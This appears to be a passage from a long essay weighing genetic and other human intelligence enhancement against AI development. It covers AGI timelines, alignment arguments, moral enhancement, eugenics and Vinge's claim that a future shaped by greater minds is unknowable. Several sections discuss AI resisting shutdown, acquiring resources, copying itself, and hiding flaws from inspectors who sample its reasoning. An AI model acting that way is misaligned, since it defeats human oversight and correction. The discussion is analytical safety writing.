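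The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, which these experts consider 80% likely. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance that it comes later or never. If they are right, children selected today have a better than even chance of growing up before AGI arrives. However, the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

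The slow and fast forecasts are partly compatible. An automated coder could arrive in 2029 and AGI in 2050 if programming turns out to be much easier to automate than law, medicine and management. Neither forecast is for superhuman intelligence, since even the institute's AGI only has to beat very good professionals. AI still looks much more likely to reach superhuman intelligence first, because its leading systems are improving within months, while enhancement has not yet produced a strongly enhanced person.

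### The value of enhancement if AI may come first

Many people conclude that genetic enhancement will come too late to affect what happens with AI. Benson-Tilsen agrees that it would be almost totally useless for this purpose if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks people shouldn't be confident that AGI will arrive that soon.

He gives two main reasons. First, he thinks AI has improved more by copying human skills than by becoming better at working things out afresh. Current systems are good at tasks that people have demonstrated many times, but they need far more examples than a person does and, in his view, rarely produce good new concepts. Second, using AI for AI research mainly speeds up programming, and he doesn't think a shortage of programming is holding back the most important ideas.

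The first reason is harder to defend now that AI has begun to do original research, including runs that have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. A new proof is more than a copy of an old one, though it can combine familiar ideas without introducing a new concept. The second reason depends on whether AGI still needs a major new idea. If better engineering of present methods is enough, faster programming could make AGI arrive much sooner. Benson-Tilsen gives good reasons to think AGI could take a long time, but not to think it probably will.

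Even a modest probability could make enhancement worth pursuing. A simple estimate of its value is:

benefit = (chance that AGI arrives after enhanced adults exist) × (reduction in risk that they would then achieve)

Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not already arrived. The chance that it will still be absent in 2062 is then 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. If AGI would otherwise end in catastrophe half the time, and enhanced adults could prevent half of those catastrophes, they would reduce the total risk by 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points. This assumes that enhanced adults would make AGI safer, but they might instead increase the risk.

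Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), a post on his blog, tsvibt, calculates in more detail how much risk people would avoid by developing an enhancement method some years earlier. In his model, the enhanced people achieve nothing for the first 20 years, then need ten stages of research to solve the alignment problem, each taking two years on average. The solution therefore comes about 40 years after the method.

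With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, a method that arrived in ten years would have about an 8% chance of leading to a solution in time. Arriving in five years would raise that to about 10%, a difference Benson-Tilsen puts at 2.3 percentage points. His rule of thumb is that the benefit of moving a plan forward by a few years is roughly the number of years multiplied by the yearly chance of AGI around when the plan would finish.

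The table shows how much depends on that yearly chance. The last column applies his model to all three rates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even chance of AGI by | AGI still absent in 2052 | AGI still absent in 2062 | Risk avoided if the method arrives in 5 years, not 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 2049 | 45% | 33% | 3.7 points |
| 5% | about 2040 | 26% | 16% | 2.3 points |
| 10% | about 2033 | 6% | 2% | 0.4 points |

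These figures are deliberately generous. In the model, AGI is certain to be disastrous unless the plan succeeds, and enhanced people eventually solve the problem. If the chance of disaster were only one in five, and enhanced people had a one in two chance of succeeding, the 2.3 points would fall to 0.23. That could still be worth a lot when human extinction is at stake, but the same money might achieve more elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen answers that so few people work on enhancement that one more would make an unusually large difference.

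Other researchers also object to planning only for the fastest cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a "long timelines" case in which AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2045. People who work on AI safety would have had 20 more years to learn and gather resources by then, and progress after automation would probably be slower than in the earlier cases. Some plans are worth much more in this case. But a child genetically selected today would be only 18 in 2045, so genetic enhancement would need even more time than this case allows.

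By 2008, Yudkowsky had chosen to work on AI, mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time. Benson-Tilsen reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that Yudkowsky now suggests enhancement as a way out of the danger from AGI, perhaps the main one, if people can first delay AGI. This condition fits his earlier view that AI will otherwise arrive first.

### What AI could do for enhancement

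The calculations above treat the two routes as independent, which Benson-Tilsen acknowledges is a simplification. The best-known case that AI would speed up biology is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He predicted that, once powerful AI existed, biologists could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. That would be enough to transform enhancement if research can solve its remaining problems.

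The results so far don't settle whether he is right. Reuters reported that in September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. AI may well have contributed something useful, but one disputed discovery is weak evidence for a tenfold speedup in biology, and it doesn't directly concern eggs, sperm or intelligence.

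Even if AI made research ten times faster, it would have a limited effect on the genetic route, because children would still take just as long to grow up. Suppose that making healthy eggs from stem cells would take scientists 20 years without AI and two years with it. The first strongly enhanced people would then turn 25 in 27 years instead of 45, so the total wait would fall by only 40%.

Brain emulation has no comparable limit. Better AI could reduce the human labour of correcting brain maps and help researchers infer how each cell behaves. Adult enhancement would fall in between, since AI could suggest better treatments but researchers would still have to wait to see how volunteers responded. AI would therefore help most with the kinds of enhancement that depend least on waiting for people to grow up. But AI might not be able to help that much until it was close to superhuman itself, which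 would leave enhancement little time to arrive first.

### What enhancement could do to AI

Human enhancement could also favour AI. Bostrom argued in The Conversation that enhanced humans would not keep up with machines, because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science and machines would overtake them sooner. He still thought it better, on balance, for more competent people to manage the change, even if it came somewhat sooner. Research on emulation could help AI before it produced any enhanced minds. Bostrom expected AI designs to borrow from partial knowledge of how the brain works.

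Benson-Tilsen thinks human enhancement could slow AI down. Companies often justify building AGI by the diseases it could cure and the wealth it could create, and that justification would be weaker if enhanced people offered a credible way to get the same benefits. He doesn't expect the effect to be large, since many developers also want money, power or status. Investors who expect AGI to be cheaper, faster and more capable than any human would also have little reason to wait for a generation of enhanced children to grow up.

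The routes also compete for people and money, and AI has far more of both. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on AI. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. Benson-Tilsen argues that the widespread belief that AGI is close has left enhancement short of funds. If so, that belief makes AI more likely to arrive first, because money that might have hastened enhancement goes to AI.

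But much of the science behind genetic enhancement doesn't depend on people who want to raise intelligence. A commenter on *SRG 4* pointed out that farmers and laboratory scientists already have reasons to pay for better cloning and gene editing. Parents who want to avoid disease, or who can't produce healthy eggs or sperm, provide another market for the same techniques. So even if a boom in AI left few researchers dedicated to enhancement, the biology it needs could still progress.

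### Feedback through generations and through software

Good's feedback loop could also work with enhanced people, but each round would have to wait for children to grow up. *Biointelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which people design more intelligent people, who then design even more intelligent people, and predicts that the gains would accumulate over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years.

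Repeated embryo selection in a laboratory would make the first gain much larger, but it wouldn't remove this delay. The same unenhanced scientists would run every round, and the feedback begins only when an enhanced person is old enough to improve the method. That person would also need time to learn. One commenter in the discussion of *SRG 4* observed that even somebody far more intelligent than von Neumann could not become an expert in every field at once, because there would not be enough time to study them all.

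Software avoids both delays. As Bostrom noted, a new copy of an artificial mind can start "fully fledged", with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. The loop may already have begun in a limited form. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure may overstate the machines' contribution.

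Suppose a company produces a new model every six months, and each one speeds up research by 5%. After 25 years and 50 models, research would be about 11 times faster (1.05⁵⁰). A single generation of enhanced people would have to speed up research elevenfold to match that. The gain from each model might shrink, and AI developers face delays too, since they need chips and electricity, and training a model takes months. But even if each new model took five years, software could improve itself five times while one child grew up.

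## Whether enhanced humans would be safer than machines

Even if AI arrives first, enhanced humans might be the safer route. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everybody. In an online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they propose making people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. They write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not.

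### The "pre-aligned" argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Enhanced humans would keep human motives. They would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the most intelligent people alive have the same basic prosocial motives as the rest of us.
2. A modest gain in intelligence would not change those motives.
3. People a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann might solve the alignment problem, and they could tell whether they had.

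If all three are true, humanity could safely give enhanced researchers a problem that is too hard for anyone alive today.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why ability matters by comparing AI research with alchemy. Believing that you can turn lead into gold should feel different from knowing how, but alchemists regularly confused the two. Today's AI researchers may be just as unable to distinguish a real solution to alignment from a plausible one. In most sciences, experiments correct such mistakes, but the first mistake with a superhuman AI might kill everyone. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, before satellites carried clocks that showed its effects. People more able than Einstein might also notice when they were rationalizing, and stop expecting an idea to work when it doesn't.

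The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement limits the claim to researchers with enough ability to design a safe AI, who would not have to become superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the remaining problems to be manageable if these people are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. They also accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

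People within the present range of human intelligence would plausibly keep human motives, but solving alignment may take people above that range. If von Neumann was a one-in-a-billion talent, he had the equivalent of an IQ of 190, and an average person who gained 50 points would still be 40 points below him. The necessary gain is modest compared with a machine superintelligence, but nobody has ever observed the motives of people above the present range.

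The condition about visible altruism is also hard to combine with genetic enhancement. An institution can judge adults by what they have done, but an embryo has no record, so the institution would have to wait until the enhanced children grew up and then choose the most altruistic. Those it turned down would have the same abilities and would be free to work elsewhere.

### Whether human motives are safe

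Vinge worried in 1993 that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He argued that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, although losers today can often copy the winners' methods or join their enterprises. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". In notes for a 2010 talk, he added that sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that amplification could also happen gradually.

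These are good reasons to doubt that human motives guarantee safety, but they don't show that a machine would be safer. Today's AI developers train their systems on human writing, which includes a great deal of rivalry and revenge. Even a machine with no evolved aggression or hostility towards people could come into conflict with them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve the goal.

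Enhanced humans would also be safer because, whatever their motives, they would still sleep, grow old, and be unable to copy themselves. Every dictator has depended on soldiers and officials willing to obey, and an enhanced dictator would too, at least until machines could replace them. An AI that can run thousands of copies of itself needs far less human help.

### Intelligence, cooperation and bias

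More intelligent people seem to cooperate more, at least in experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones reviewed experiments with this game at American universities and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

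The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos divided people into two groups by intelligence test score and had them play the game repeatedly. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring group and declined in the lower-scoring one. When the game was likely to end sooner, which made cooperation less rewarding, the difference between the groups disappeared. The more intelligent players had apparently learned when cooperation was worthwhile, which doesn't mean they cared more about the other player. If an enhanced elite no longer needed anyone else, the same ability might lead it to stop cooperating.

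In a 2013 review of many studies, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found almost no relationship between intelligence and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people. This is evidence against the fictional stereotype of the evil genius, but it also suggests that raising intelligence would not by itself make people kinder.

The findings on bias offer less hope that enhanced researchers would see through their own mistakes. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded in 2013 that people's tendency to favour evidence for their own side has very little to do with their intelligence. In an earlier study, West and Stanovich had found that more intelligent people were, if anything, slightly worse at recognizing that they were as biased as others. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about people far more able than anyone in these studies,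 so the results don't refute them. But if self-correction came with intelligence, the most intelligent people tested should already show it, and they mostly don't. An institute would therefore need to select researchers for self-correction and train them in it.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes a related objection. He estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, but that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. He concludes that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. The 11 million figure is probably too high, since it assumes that the whole world scores as well as the rich countries used to set the scale.

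His inference also requires comparing people who have very high IQs with everybody else. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and half of them have an IQ above 145. Then about one in 22,000 people above that score does this work, compared with one in 16 million of the rest. High scorers would be about 700 times as likely to do it, even though almost nobody in either group does. But high scorers could also be far more likely to build AI, so the comparison has to include that work too.

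### The power to do harm

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous even if nearly everyone stayed decent. More intelligent people would speed up science, which would make it easier for a few malicious or deranged people to use weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that cognitive enhancement should not proceed without moral enhancement, by which they meant strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice.

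Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, start from the claim that harming is easier than helping. Most people with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save that many lives. There are also many more ways to damage a working system, such as a human body, than to improve it. As technology gives people more power, the greatest harm they can do increases. The extreme is what Persson and Savulescu call "ultimate harm", which would make worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever.

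Suppose that 1,000 people could build a weapon capable of ending civilization, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year. The yearly risk would be about 0.1%. If enhancement raised the number of people who could build it to a million, the risk would be about 63%, even though the average person would be no worse than before. This is mainly an argument against giving enhancement to everyone, while Vinge's fear of an elite is mainly a reason not to restrict it.

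Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replied that doing without enhancement is dangerous too, because climate change might do irreversible damage before unenhanced scientists find a solution. Persson and Savulescu had drawn a comparison with a lottery, saying it would be "almost crazy" to accept a 1% chance of losing everything for a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton objected that the gain from faster science would be small only for people who already live well, and that many others suffer from diseases and crop failures that science might prevent.

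Moral enhancement would require much new science, as Persson and Savulescu admit. The hormone oxytocin can increase trust and generosity, but apparently mainly towards members of one's own group. In one set of experiments, people given oxytocin became more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own to save a larger group. The people running a moral enhancement programme would also have the moral faults it was meant to correct. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow objects that the term "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of morality, under which alcohol and ecstasy could also make people more moral.

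The philosopher John Harris argued that if cognitive enhancement had to wait for moral enhancement, people would go on dying of diseases that enhanced scientists might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the wait would delay moral enhancement itself. They propose giving cognitive enhancement first to the researchers trying to develop moral enhancement. Once those researchers had a safe method, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement too.

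This plan could work for drugs, because a clinic can ask adults to take one pill before giving them another. It would be much harder to apply to embryos. Parents would have to accept moral enhancement for a child who couldn't refuse it, and a genetically enhanced researcher would take decades to grow up. The plan also requires the first researchers to be trustworthy before anyone has a way to make them so.

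### How far values would change

Embryo selection with today's methods should hardly change anyone's motives, but larger genetic changes could alter motives as well as intelligence. Animal experiments can't show whether an unusually able person will still care about ordinary people.

Enhancement could also change children's values without directly affecting the genes for temperament. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that parents who ignore warnings about enhancement might be unusually overconfident, and might recruit their children to their own causes. People might persecute enhanced children and make them hostile. Teachers and officials might find the children hard to understand, and so would be worse at passing on values to them or noticing when they lied. Benson-Tilsen compares an increase in ability without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.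 These effects depend on how society treats the children, so they would be easier to prevent than a genetic side effect.

A mind that is enhanced without limit might lose its old attachments. Vinge argued that a mind of fixed capacity could not last forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the person it once was. If it felt little for its earlier self, it might feel even less for people who had never been enhanced.

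*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) compares enhancement with growing up. Children change profoundly as they mature, and we don't think this is bad for them. That is a good reply to the worry that enhancement would harm the person who changes, but other people want to know whether the new person will still care about them. Parents have a fair idea of what their children will become because billions of people have already grown up, whereas nobody has seen a mind grow beyond the human range.

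The problem is most severe for emulations. An accurate emulation would begin with the original person's values, but if it ran a thousand times faster, it would experience more than 80 years between monthly meetings of an oversight board. Increasing its intelligence slowly would not be enough if the pace were slow only by the board's calendar.

Copying could change the values of a whole population even if no copy changed. If one emulation in 1,000 cared only about work, and its owners made 10% more copies of it than of the others in each round, half of all emulations would share that trait after about 73 rounds. Vinge also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make it hard even to tell whose values had changed.

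Emulations would also offer a safeguard that other enhanced people lack. Researchers could store the original emulation, compare it with later versions, and ask it whether it approved of what they had become. If it didn't, the researchers could restore it, unless the later versions had already gained enough power to stop them. This wouldn't work for children with edited genes, because they have no earlier version.

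### Whether enhancement would make AI safer

Even if enhanced people had good motives, they might increase the danger from AI by speeding up its development. Benson-Tilsen considers this possibility in two essays. The first, *HIA and X-risk part 1* on his blog tsvibt, argues that enhancement would lower the risk. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) The second collects reasons it might raise the risk. He doesn't believe all of them, and says he was looking for any argument that might change his mind.

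His shortest argument uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one study they cite, researchers asked Californians to choose among combinations of electricity price and reliability. About 60% of customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. Most customers in that other group also preferred their own service, and under 6% chose the more reliable one.

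The test is to ask someone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad overall whether lowering it would be good. A person who answers no is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few possible levels can be local optima of this kind, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one, and the person should explain why it is.

Human hearts are probably about the right size for human bodies because evolution would have selected against much larger or smaller ones. Bostrom and Ord argue that this reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, partly because modern life makes different demands than life on the savanna did.

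Another possible explanation is that change itself is disruptive. To test it, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison that enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and a gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Many years later, the poison disappears, and people are about to become more intelligent than they were at the start. Almost nobody would put poison back in the water to prevent this, so disruption is probably not the real objection.

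Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the risk from AI. He writes that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

The weakest step is the claim that lower intelligence would not reduce the risk. People who weren't intelligent enough to build AGI would be in no danger from it. Less intelligent people might still build it eventually and be worse at making it safe, but whether that is a greater danger depends on how much intelligence speeds up research on building AGI and on making it safe, which the reversal test can't show. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test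 therefore supports a gain of 5 points better than a gain of 100.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. Likewise, it's easier to build an AI that does great damage than one that benefits people. People might also get only one attempt at AGI, in which case they would have to understand it in advance. Since extra intelligence supplies ideas, it should help good projects more than bad ones.

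Persson and Savulescu start from the same asymmetry but reach the opposite conclusion. They think people already have most of the knowledge they need to do great harm, or soon will, so the danger grows with the number of people who can use it. Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest if humanity already knows how to build a dangerous AI and lacks only the knowledge to make it safe. But he also thinks AGI still requires difficult new ideas, and if he is right, enhanced people could supply those too.

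How much enhanced humans would speed up alignment research relative to AGI development matters more than whether they would speed up both. Suppose that, at the present pace, researchers would build AGI in 20 years and solve alignment in 40. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 20, which would still be too late. Alignment would come first only if enhancement sped it up more than twice as much as AGI. Suppose also that governments need 15 years to agree on a treaty banning AGI, and that enhancement would not shorten the negotiations. Without enhancement they would finish in time, but with it they would be five years late.

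Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect the unfavourable case. He argues that enhancement would speed up theoretical research on new approaches to AI more than large training runs that scale up proven methods, because the research depends more on difficult ideas. Theoretical research is also harder to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers, whereas large training runs need data centres that inspectors can find.

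Human enhancement might help alignment research less than it helps AI development. AI developers can try many ideas at once and see which work, but many alignment problems may not appear until AGI exists. Alignment research may also depend more on patience and humility, which enhancement aimed at IQ might not improve. The public and politicians, most of whom would be unenhanced adults, would need about as much time as before to understand the danger and agree on rules. Once AI researchers were far enough ahead, regulators might become unable to stop them, as sometimes happens with tax evasion and film piracy.

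Enhancement could also push competitors to develop AI faster. AI companies might hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or regulate them. A country that saw a rival enhancing its population might speed up its own work on AGI. These effects could begin decades before any enhanced child started work, because people would be reacting to what they expected. That makes them more urgent than the faster research enhanced people might do, which would have to wait until they grew up.

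Against this, tsvibt suggests that more intelligent AI researchers might stop building AGI. Someone who understands exponential growth worries about a pandemic after the first thousand cases, and someone who understood AGI well enough might be similarly alarmed. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings that AGI is too dangerous to build if the warnings came from many people obviously more able than today's developers.

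Benson-Tilsen concedes that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but some have also understood the danger and gone ahead anyway. Good, for example, wanted people to build a superhuman machine early because he believed human survival depended on it. Greater intelligence would not necessarily have changed his mind.

### The assumption that unaligned AI kills everyone

*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody has solved alignment, and that alignment is extremely difficult to solve. The claim that faster AI research is always bad depends on this assumption, as does the prediction that researchers would stop once they understood what they were building. The argument that people get only one attempt depends on the slightly weaker assumption that the first failure would be irreversible.

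Suppose instead that AGI built without a solution to alignment would be disastrous one time in five. Enhanced researchers who solved alignment would then prevent a fifth as many disasters as Benson-Tilsen assumes, and faster AI research would cause a fifth as many, so the balance between the two effects would stay the same. But in the other four cases, earlier AGI would bring benefits such as new medicines sooner, which Benson-Tilsen's assumption rules out. There would also be less reason to accept the dangers of creating superhuman researchers.

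The reversal test, the claim that good outcomes need more ideas, and the worry about capable but unwise people do not depend on this assumption and apply equally to engineered diseases. Many of the objections would matter less if governments stopped AI development first, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Without a halt, the case for enhancement depends on enhancement helping alignment research more than AGI development, and nobody has evidence that it would.

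### Inequality, pressure, eugenics and consent

The first users of strong enhancement would probably be rich, and even a small group of users could dominate the top of the ability range. If 1% of children gained 50 IQ points, they would make up about four fifths of the people in their generation with IQs above 145. Vinge's elite might form this way even if nobody intended it.

Benson-Tilsen replies that society has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stages are over. He also thinks wide access would be safer, because it would help the moral majority restrain a dangerous minority. Fenton cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan's point that one person's enhancement can become more useful when others are enhanced too. These are good reasons to subsidize enhancement, but subsidies that arrived 20 years late would leave the first group a generation ahead. Wide access would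 also make it harder to limit enhancement to a few altruistic researchers.

Parents could face growing pressure to enhance their children even if enhancement stayed legally voluntary. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, doubted that greater intelligence would help anybody if everyone had it, and asked what status Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. Bostrom and Ord reply that intelligence is valuable for more than rank, since smarter people could cure diseases that affect everyone.

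That reply shows that society might gain, but it doesn't remove the pressure. A woman who could conceive naturally might feel obliged to go through IVF, with its hormone injections and minor surgery, so that her child could keep up. Parents might also become less accepting of a child who turned out ordinary. Such children would be common, since about a quarter of those chosen from ten embryos would be less intelligent than the average of their possible siblings.

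The history of eugenics gives people good reason to distrust programmes that aim to raise a population's intelligence. In the twentieth century, American states sterilized more than 60,000 people. Officials had labelled many of them "feeble-minded", sometimes because of intelligence tests. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 people and murdered many disabled people. Defenders of embryo selection reply that those governments used force, while today's parents choose for themselves and nobody prevents anyone from having children.

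This difference is important, but it might not last if governments came to see enhancement as necessary for survival or competing with a rival. Benson-Tilsen warns that a regime that forced people to use enhancement might also force them to work on AGI. Banning enhancement while allowing treatment for disease would also be a difficult safeguard to apply, because some changes could reasonably count as either. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* gives the example of an 80-year-old who regains the stamina and eyesight of his twenties.

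Future children cannot consent to being enhanced. The usual reply is that no child consents to her genes or her upbringing. On moral enhancement, Persson and Savulescu similarly argue that ordinary child-rearing also involves a great deal of coercion for the child's own good. With embryo selection, the child would not have existed if her parents had chosen differently, so it's hard to say that the choice harmed her. But a mistake in editing an embryo could harm a child who would otherwise have been healthy.

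The reply is weakest for a child whom a government or institute creates to work on alignment. She could refuse the work when she grew up, but the people who paid for her enhancement would be counting on her to accept.

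## Whether unenhanced people could understand a world run by greater minds

If enhanced people or machines came to surpass everyone alive today, unenhanced people would have to live with decisions they might be unable to follow, even if those decisions were well meant. Vinge met this problem as a young writer, when he tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. The magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it, writing, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is brilliant, but he still has to come up with the character's ideas.

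### The argument for an unknowable future

Vinge later made a similar claim about the real future. In 1993 he reported that science-fiction writers trying to predict what technology would do increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. He had no direct evidence about what lay beyond the wall and relied on a comparison with animals, which could not have foreseen what humans would do. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview (Kelly, 1995), he said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point".

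His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds greater than ours will set the course of events.
2. A lesser mind cannot model a greater mind's choices.
3. To foresee events, people need a model of the choices that drive them.
4. Human foresight therefore ends when greater minds take over.

Yudkowsky (2007) called this the event horizon school, one of three schools of thought about the Singularity. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that hides everything inside from outside observers. The school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better brains will differ in kind from anything we know. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

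Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claim rules out many popular forecasts. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 is trying to outguess the minds that will be designing computers by then. The strong claim would also rule out Vinge's own prediction that greater minds would quickly create still greater ones.

Vinge often defended a weaker claim. In a 1998 email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he said only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he enjoyed speculating about the aftermath, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". If it is only less knowable, people can still ask which parts of it they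 could know about, and how much.

Greater minds might not set the course of events. Very intelligent people do not always seek power, and the physicist Michael Nielsen noted in 1998 that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called dominant on Earth, because they dominate different parts of it. If greater minds cared mainly about things that people ignore, much of ordinary life might go on as before. But their indifference would not guarantee that, since humans have destroyed the habitats of many species they had no interest in.

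### Predicting the result without the moves

The premise that a lesser mind cannot model a greater one treats three abilities as one: predicting what a mind will do, verifying that its result is right, and understanding why it is right. People often have one of these abilities without the others.

Chess gives the premise its best support. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of its moves. *What is Vinge's principle?* limits this reasoning to "rich" domains, where the weaker player can't already play perfectly. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because an attentive adult never has to lose. A superintelligence couldn't play it better, and its opponent could list its best moves in advance.

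A chess novice can often predict who will win a game. *Belief in Intelligence* imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", in front of a spectator too weak at chess to tell their play apart. The spectator would guess the same move for both men in any given position, but he should still bet on Kasparov. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 350 points above his opponent, roughly Kasparov's lead over many grandmasters at his peak, should score about 88% of the available points. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, watching a more capable mind normally makes us less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

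The spectator can predict the outcome because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. He knows this from the rules of chess, but he can't learn from them what the winner will do with the prize money. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that people could predict what a superintelligence would do by looking at the values of whoever creates the first one, since it would have great power to make the world fit those values. This works only if the creators succeed in giving it the aims they intended. Bostrom also recognized that knowing the aim might not be enough. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure still might not know what physical arrangement of the universe would do that.

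Chess also restricts what a player can do. A novice can't imagine every move a strong program might make, but as Arbital notes, he knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in the real world. If a greater mind set out to eliminate malaria, people could reasonably predict that malaria would decline. But they might have no idea whether it would use a vaccine, alter every mosquito, or do something no biologist has thought of, and the side effects would depend on the method.

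Hal Finney, a programmer, argued in the 1998 debate that even insects can predict humans well enough for some purposes. A butterfly has no concept of a human being, but it avoids large animals, so it escapes some people who try to catch it. Cockroaches and lice thrive among humans. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict the simpler aspects of posthuman behaviour, even if posthuman thoughts were far beyond us.

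But the insects that live with us today are the ones whose instincts happened to work. The dodo had no fear of people, which did it no harm while Mauritius was uninhabited. Dutch sailors landed there in 1598, and the dodo was extinct within about a century. A crude model can serve an animal well for a very long time, then fail without warning as soon as something new arrives.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

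At a meeting in 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole is said to have walked silently to the blackboard and worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same result. Mathematicians already knew that the number had factors, but not what they were, and Cole said finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". His audience could check the answer by long multiplication, although they had not predicted it and did not know how he had found it.

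Unenhanced people could use a greater mind's work wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They could test a new alloy or run a new program without following the reasoning behind it. A new constitution, or a drug whose effects appear after 30 years, would be far harder to check because they would have to live with the result before they could judge it.

Unenhanced people might check part of a greater mind's reasoning. Suppose a plan contains 100,000 steps and inspectors can examine only 1% of them, chosen at random. If 1,000 steps contain honest mistakes, the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one. If the plan has a single fatal flaw, they will miss it 99% of the time. Sampling can therefore show that a greater mind is careless, but it is unlikely to reveal a single flaw that the mind has hidden.

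People can also approve the mind instead of each decision. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, any designer of a more intelligent successor likewise must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. Deep Blue's programmers could rely on having written its rules themselves, but the developers of today's trained networks cannot, and neither can parents who choose an embryo by its polygenic score. They would be approving a record of good results more than a design they understood.

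People can also understand events they can't predict. Geologists understand why earthquakes happen along the San Andreas Fault, but they can't say when the next large one will come. Historians might similarly explain a greater mind's decision after seeing its effects, even if nobody could have predicted it.

### Limits that bind every mind

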